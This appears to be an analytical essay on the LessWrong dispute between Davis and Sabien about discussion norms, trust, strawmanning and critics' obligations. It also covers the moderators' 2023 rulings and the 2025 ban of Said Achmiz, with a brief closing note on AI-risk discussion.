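In May 2025, Sabien made a broader argument for trust. He had posted a list of prompts for the party game Truth or Dare, which some readers found exciting and others threatening. He attributed such differences to a feedback loop. People who expect others to exploit them put up defences, which make others wary. More trusting people stop inviting them, so they end up in worse company and their expectations come true. People who expect kindness tend to receive it. For example, friends can do one another favours for years without keeping track, until one of them starts insisting on exact repayment. Sabien concluded that Davis's methods suit a hostile environment, but that using and recommending them destroys the chance of building a better one.

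He illustrates the problem with a game called a stag hunt. Each of five hunters can spend 2 units of resources to catch a rabbit worth 3, or spend 5 hunting a stag, which returns 10 to each of them if all five take part. A successful stag hunt gains each hunter 5, compared with 1 for a rabbit. But if one hunter goes after a rabbit, the other four lose everything they spent, and anyone who started with only 5 units has nothing left. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by deserting a hunt that the others will join, and people desert because they expect others to.

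This game fits some parts of an argument better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. In *Basics*, Sabien observes that in a hostile setting, admitting a gap in one's case only invites attack, but it can be very productive when the other person will help fill the gap. So someone who wants only the truth may still hide their doubts from a person they do not trust.

Davis replied in January 2026. He accepted that expectations can affect whether friends exchange favours, though he suspected that some groups have more trust mainly because their members were already more trustworthy. He denied that the same applies to finding out what is true, because people have partly conflicting interests over chores but there is only one reality to be right about. Trusting a source of information, such as a barometer, does not require exchanging favours with it. Davis thinks that when a disagreement persists,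 each side usually distrusts the other because it correctly sees that the other is biased, so cooperating would mean giving in to each other's biases.

In his model of this, two people look at a series of grey objects. Jade sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby sees 20% as red. To cooperate, Ruby accepts Jade's judgement about green, the colour Jade cares about, and Jade accepts Ruby's about red. They now agree that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red. This settles their dispute but combines their errors, because all the objects are grey. To get the right answer, each has to refuse to see things the other's way and insist on checking against a colour chart.

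The arithmetic is right, but the model does not describe what Sabien proposes. He writes that two people who disagree should both "try to see more of what's true" rather than try to converge with each other. Davis quotes this but replies that people who handle disagreements like personal conflicts will naturally trade concessions. The model cannot show that, because it assumes the trade. Under Sabien's second guideline, Jade would say that an object looks green to her and Ruby would say that it looks grey. If their errors are independent, they would both say grey for 64 of every 100 objects and would need to check only the other 36.

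One of Sabien's sample requests comes closer to what Davis fears. In it, a person struggling with an argument asks the other person to look back and note anything they agree with, and promises to do the same. The request is only for agreement that already exists, but someone who wants to be polite could easily find more than there is.

One commenter on Davis's reply objected that reporting one's beliefs honestly is already a form of cooperation, since nobody in a contest would give away an advantage in information. Davis's story of the stolen bread supports this. The thief doesn't need the policeman's help to reason well, but the policeman can't learn what the thief knows unless the thief chooses to tell him. Davis is right that people can reason well on their own, but they depend on others for evidence that only others have.

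Other commenters questioned whether lasting disagreement shows dishonesty. One, who had objected that Aumann described only an end state, knew of just one paper arguing that people can reach it efficiently, and said its method needs 236,864 runs of a subroutine to give two people an even chance of coming within 50 percentile points of each other. Another pointed out that honest people often stop before they have shared all their evidence, because the rest would take too long to explain or is confidential. A bias about something else can also prevent agreement. Someone whose belief in God affects their view of the Cold War may be unable to explain why they reject an argument about export controls today, even though they have no stake in the controls.

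Another comment is relevant to the Fifth Guideline. Two honest people at the bus stop will not agree if one mistakes the other for a swindler who lies about bus times. Unlike Davis's barometer, the person under suspicion can correct this mistake if the other gives them another chance to explain.

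## What a critic owes the author

Davis and Sabien also disagreed about how well a critic must understand an author before criticising them. This disagreement began with the blunt speaker in Davis's essay on convergence, who admits to arguing partly to gain status. Davis assumed that such a person was not engaging in the "collaborative truth-seeking" that Sabien recommends. Sabien took this mistake as proof that Davis could not pass an Ideological Turing Test on the post and was attacking a strawman.

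### Proving that a critic has attacked a strawman

Davis accepted that he could not pass the test. His question about what the Fifth Guideline ruled out was still unanswered when he published his reply on strawmanning. In it, he argued that he had responded to the published text of *Basics* because he had no access to Sabien's private beliefs. He had written "I suppose" and said that he did not know what Sabien meant by words such as "defection" and "bad faith". He had also invented the speaker, so he could not have known in advance what Sabien thought of the case.

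In the comments, Davis distinguished a strawman from a misunderstanding. Authors can say "that's not what I meant" without giving reasons, because they know best what they meant. But an accusation of strawmanning implies that the critic should have read more carefully, which others can check against the text. Davis therefore wants the accuser to quote a passage from the criticism and show how it misrepresents the original. He had tried to do this himself in a dispute over pronouns, when he accused Yudkowsky of attributing a simple mistake to an opponent and quoted her article to show that she had not made it.

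Davis's reading of the Fifth Guideline was reasonable. Someone who announces that they are not treating the other person as a partner hardly seems to be following the guideline, or Sabien's further advice to remember that the two may have misunderstood each other. Achmiz and Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong administrator, had both read the guideline in roughly the same way.

Davis also said that if he had to argue Sabien's side, he would quote the advice to look for more of the truth instead of converging with each other. He thought he had allowed for this, since his complaint was that "for convergence" added nothing to "aim for truth". But his essay did not quote the advice, and he conceded that a revised version perhaps should.

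The weakest part of Davis's defence was his claim that a true accusation would be easy to prove. A commenter objected that proving one could be very hard, so the lack of proof was not strong evidence that Sabien was wrong. Suppose half of such accusations are true and nobody can prove a false one. If accusers prove 80% of the true ones, an unproved accusation has a 17% chance of being true. If they prove only 20%, the chance is 44%, and the lack of proof is only weak evidence against the accusation. Davis withdrew the word "easy" but still thought an accusation needed an explanation to be credible. He admitted this was awkward, because he would sometimes say that he thought someone was lying but could not prove it.

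The commenter added that an author may recognise a pattern across many conversations even if no single conversation would convince an outsider. Sabien's objection went back to December 2021, when he accidentally published an unfinished draft of *Basics* for ten minutes and Davis posted a comment that began "This is insane". Davis later apologised.

### Understanding an author before criticising them

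Davis could see why someone might want critics to pass an Ideological Turing Test first, since two people cannot debate a claim until they agree on what it is. But he thought people could often find a flaw in an idea without understanding it exactly as its author does. If critics had to pass the test, they would tell him less often when his own ideas were bad. The test also gives authors a kind of veto, because they decide who has passed.

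The response to his essay on convergence supports him. A later reviewer thought Davis had misunderstood what Sabien was aiming for, but still recommended the essay because it raised reasonable interpretations of the guideline and showed what was wrong with them. The essay itself failed the test, but it led gjm to write the explanation that Sabien accepted and that therefore passed.

Sabien also made a less demanding suggestion, that Davis could have asked Bensinger "did you mean X?" before publishing the "Physicist Motors" essay. Davis answered that he had never heard of such a rule, and that intellectuals regularly publish criticism without checking it with the author. He cited Yudkowsky's published reply to François Chollet, who had argued that explosive growth in machine intelligence was impossible.

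Asking Bensinger what he meant by "role-playing" would have cleared that up, but the objection to Goodwill, which Bensinger welcomed, would have remained. Checking an interpretation is often worth the small effort, but a critic who skips it may still be right.

### The dishonest author

Sabien's main concern was the burden that repeated misreading puts on authors. An author whose critic misrepresents a post can either let the wrong version spread or take the time to correct each error. Sabien therefore wanted critics to help close the gap between what they had understood and what the author meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment.

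Davis worried about who would decide whether a critic had done enough. Sabien thought the acceptable range was wide, somewhere between zero and a billion, and that almost everyone else on LessWrong stayed within it. A moderator used a similar numerical example to explain Davis's worry. Most people might want criticism to score between 4 and 12 on some scale, but if authors can set their own limits, one could demand a score both above 8 and below 6, which no criticism could meet.

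Davis illustrated the danger with an imaginary author called Mallory, who never admits that she is wrong, even when it is obvious. If critics had to be civil or charitable by her standards, she could reject all of them and keep adding false ideas to the forum's shared map. Davis wanted to let people criticise her without her agreement, in discussions among many people. Sabien responded by applying the name to a critic who keeps misrepresenting other people's posts. He thought a forum should remove such a critic, who could publish rebuttals elsewhere.

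Davis accepted that open criticism gives an advantage to people with more time to argue, much as courts favour those who can afford a better lawyer. But he thought every solution he knew of had worse problems. He would rather let the argument continue than trust a well-meaning moderator to decide who deserves to speak, and he hoped LessWrong's readers would act as an unusually intelligent jury.

Habryka's description of voting on LessWrong casts doubt on that hope. He believes that many people vote on the first comment in a thread, but that about three replies later almost all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in the dispute. This is his impression, since he does not look at individual votes. If he is right, most of the readers Davis relies on to judge the argument have left by the time the outcome starts to depend on who has more patience.

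The Mallory example is a good reason not to let authors decide which criticism counts, but it is a weaker objection to rules that other people can check. For example, a forum could ask critics to quote the passage they are attacking, as Davis asks of anyone who alleges a strawman. This would take critics a little more time and make misreadings easier to spot. Mallory could not use the rule to dismiss an accurate quotation.

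### The moderators' decisions in 2023

The dispute became practical in April 2023, when Arnold announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (Arnold 2023) that the moderators were reviewing their rules. One user suggested *Basics* as a standard for the whole site. Achmiz objected to making any post the standard if some users in good standing could not discuss it. LessWrong lets authors bar people from commenting on their posts, and Sabien had barred both Davis and Achmiz.

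Sabien then published "Killing Socrates", an essay about a general pattern of commenting on LessWrong that alluded to Achmiz without naming him. Commenters named him and debated whether he was good for the site, but he could not reply there. When gjm published his post on convergence soon afterwards, Sabien and Achmiz argued again in the comments. Sabien said that Achmiz had described his conduct so inaccurately that it amounted to lying, which Achmiz denied.

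On 14 April, Arnold opened a public discussion of the case in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (Arnold 2023). The preliminary verdict suspended both men until they reached an agreement with the moderators. Each could promise to change his behaviour significantly, accept a technical limit on his participation, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

Sabien wanted strawmen corrected within about a day. Arnold agreed that strawmanning was bad but said the moderators would not intervene in most cases. He advised users to downvote a strawmanning comment and reply once to say that it seemed false. He was already spending about 40 hours that week on this one conflict. He thought the "Physicist Motors" essay strawmanned Sabien in some way, but he found it useful and considered its upvotes reasonable.

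Sabien predicted that even a modest move towards his standards would have kept some valued contributors who had left. Another commenter said that he sometimes avoided posting because he doubted anyone would resolve an argument that went badly. He suggested letting users call in a moderator a limited number of times a month. One moderator replied that a single judge would not settle such disputes, because the moderators disagreed among themselves and the losing side would want to appeal. A jury of ten might do better, but it would take ten times as much work.

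Arnold thought it moderately likely that the moderators would write an official list of norms using many ideas from *Basics*. He wanted them to write it themselves, since some users were uncomfortable with Sabien setting the terms. In a comment, he criticised Sabien for calling his list "the basics" rather than his own preferred norms while preventing Davis from commenting on it. He proposed that everyone should be able to comment on posts promoting norms for the whole site. One user who opposed adopting Sabien's list thought Davis had described the basic difficulty well, which was that following most rules of discussion does not reliably improve it.

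After further discussion, Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week, a restriction that lasted three months. He was responding to Achmiz's view that authors must always answer requests for examples or definitions, and that readers should take a failure to answer as a sign of ignorance. Arnold agreed that silence was some evidence against an idea. But an author might also be busy, or expect the conversation to be unproductive, and Arnold did not want authors to feel they had to reply.

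Davis called the restriction arbitrary, since readers could already downvote Achmiz and authors could bar him from their posts. Habryka answered that new authors would not know whom to bar, and that downvoted comments still reach the author and start long arguments.

### The ban on Achmiz in 2025

On 22 August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka 2025), he described a typical exchange in which Achmiz asks a question implying the author has done something wrong, the author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate. This continues until the author gives up. If someone objects to the implied accusation, Achmiz says he was only discussing the subject. Habryka later pointed out that his main examples did not come from the arguments with Sabien.

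Part of Habryka's reasoning is that behaviour that is hard to prove needs a harsher penalty. If someone gains G from breaking a rule and the chance of being caught is p, the penalty must exceed G/p to deter them. A rule that moderators can enforce only one time in ten therefore needs a penalty more than ten times the gain. Davis drew almost the opposite lesson from the difficulty of proof. He wanted readers to doubt an accusation of strawmanning until someone had explained it. Habryka's formula leaves out the risk of punishing the wrong person, which is greater when the evidence is ambiguous.

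Habryka drew general guidelines from the case. One makes commenters partly responsible for what others read into their words, especially if many people consistently read them the same way and the ambiguity helps the commenter in a conflict. This gives moderators more room to judge implications than Davis's focus on the published text would. Another guideline is that people should not win arguments by outlasting their opponents, which addresses the weakness of open criticism that Davis had admitted. Neither guideline requires a critic to pass an Ideological Turing Test.

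Habryka shared some of Davis's fear of Mallory. He wrote that in many professional communities, people protect one another's reputations, so outsiders cannot learn whom to trust. He credited Achmiz with helping to keep LessWrong from becoming such a place, but thought Achmiz's damage to discussion outweighed this. He considered appointing a panel of judges but decided against it because he expected its members to put in less effort than someone personally responsible for the site. His decision makes it clear who is accountable, but it relies on the kind of moderator's judgement that Davis distrusted.

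The evidence for the damage is disputed. Habryka wrote that many leading authors had named Achmiz as a major reason for not posting. Achmiz called the claim dubious and pointed to two cases in which, he said, the author's view differed from what Habryka had reported. Comparing how much such authors posted before and after the ban would be a better test than either man's account, although other changes to the site could also affect the result.

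### Arguments about AI risk

The dispute has little connection to arguments about AI risk. Davis mentions AI in the essay only when he compares debate to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real examples. He later linked the essay in comment threads about the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with AI risk. In October 2023, he wrote a dialogue about AI alignment as a two-sided debate. The moderators' rules affect discussion of AI risk more directly, because many people who work on AI alignment use LessWrong professionally. In the 2023 policy review, Arnold asked how much of the existing discussion of AI people should know before joining in. Requiring more background would spare experts from answering the same objections repeatedly, but it could keep out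 a newcomer who has noticed a real mistake.
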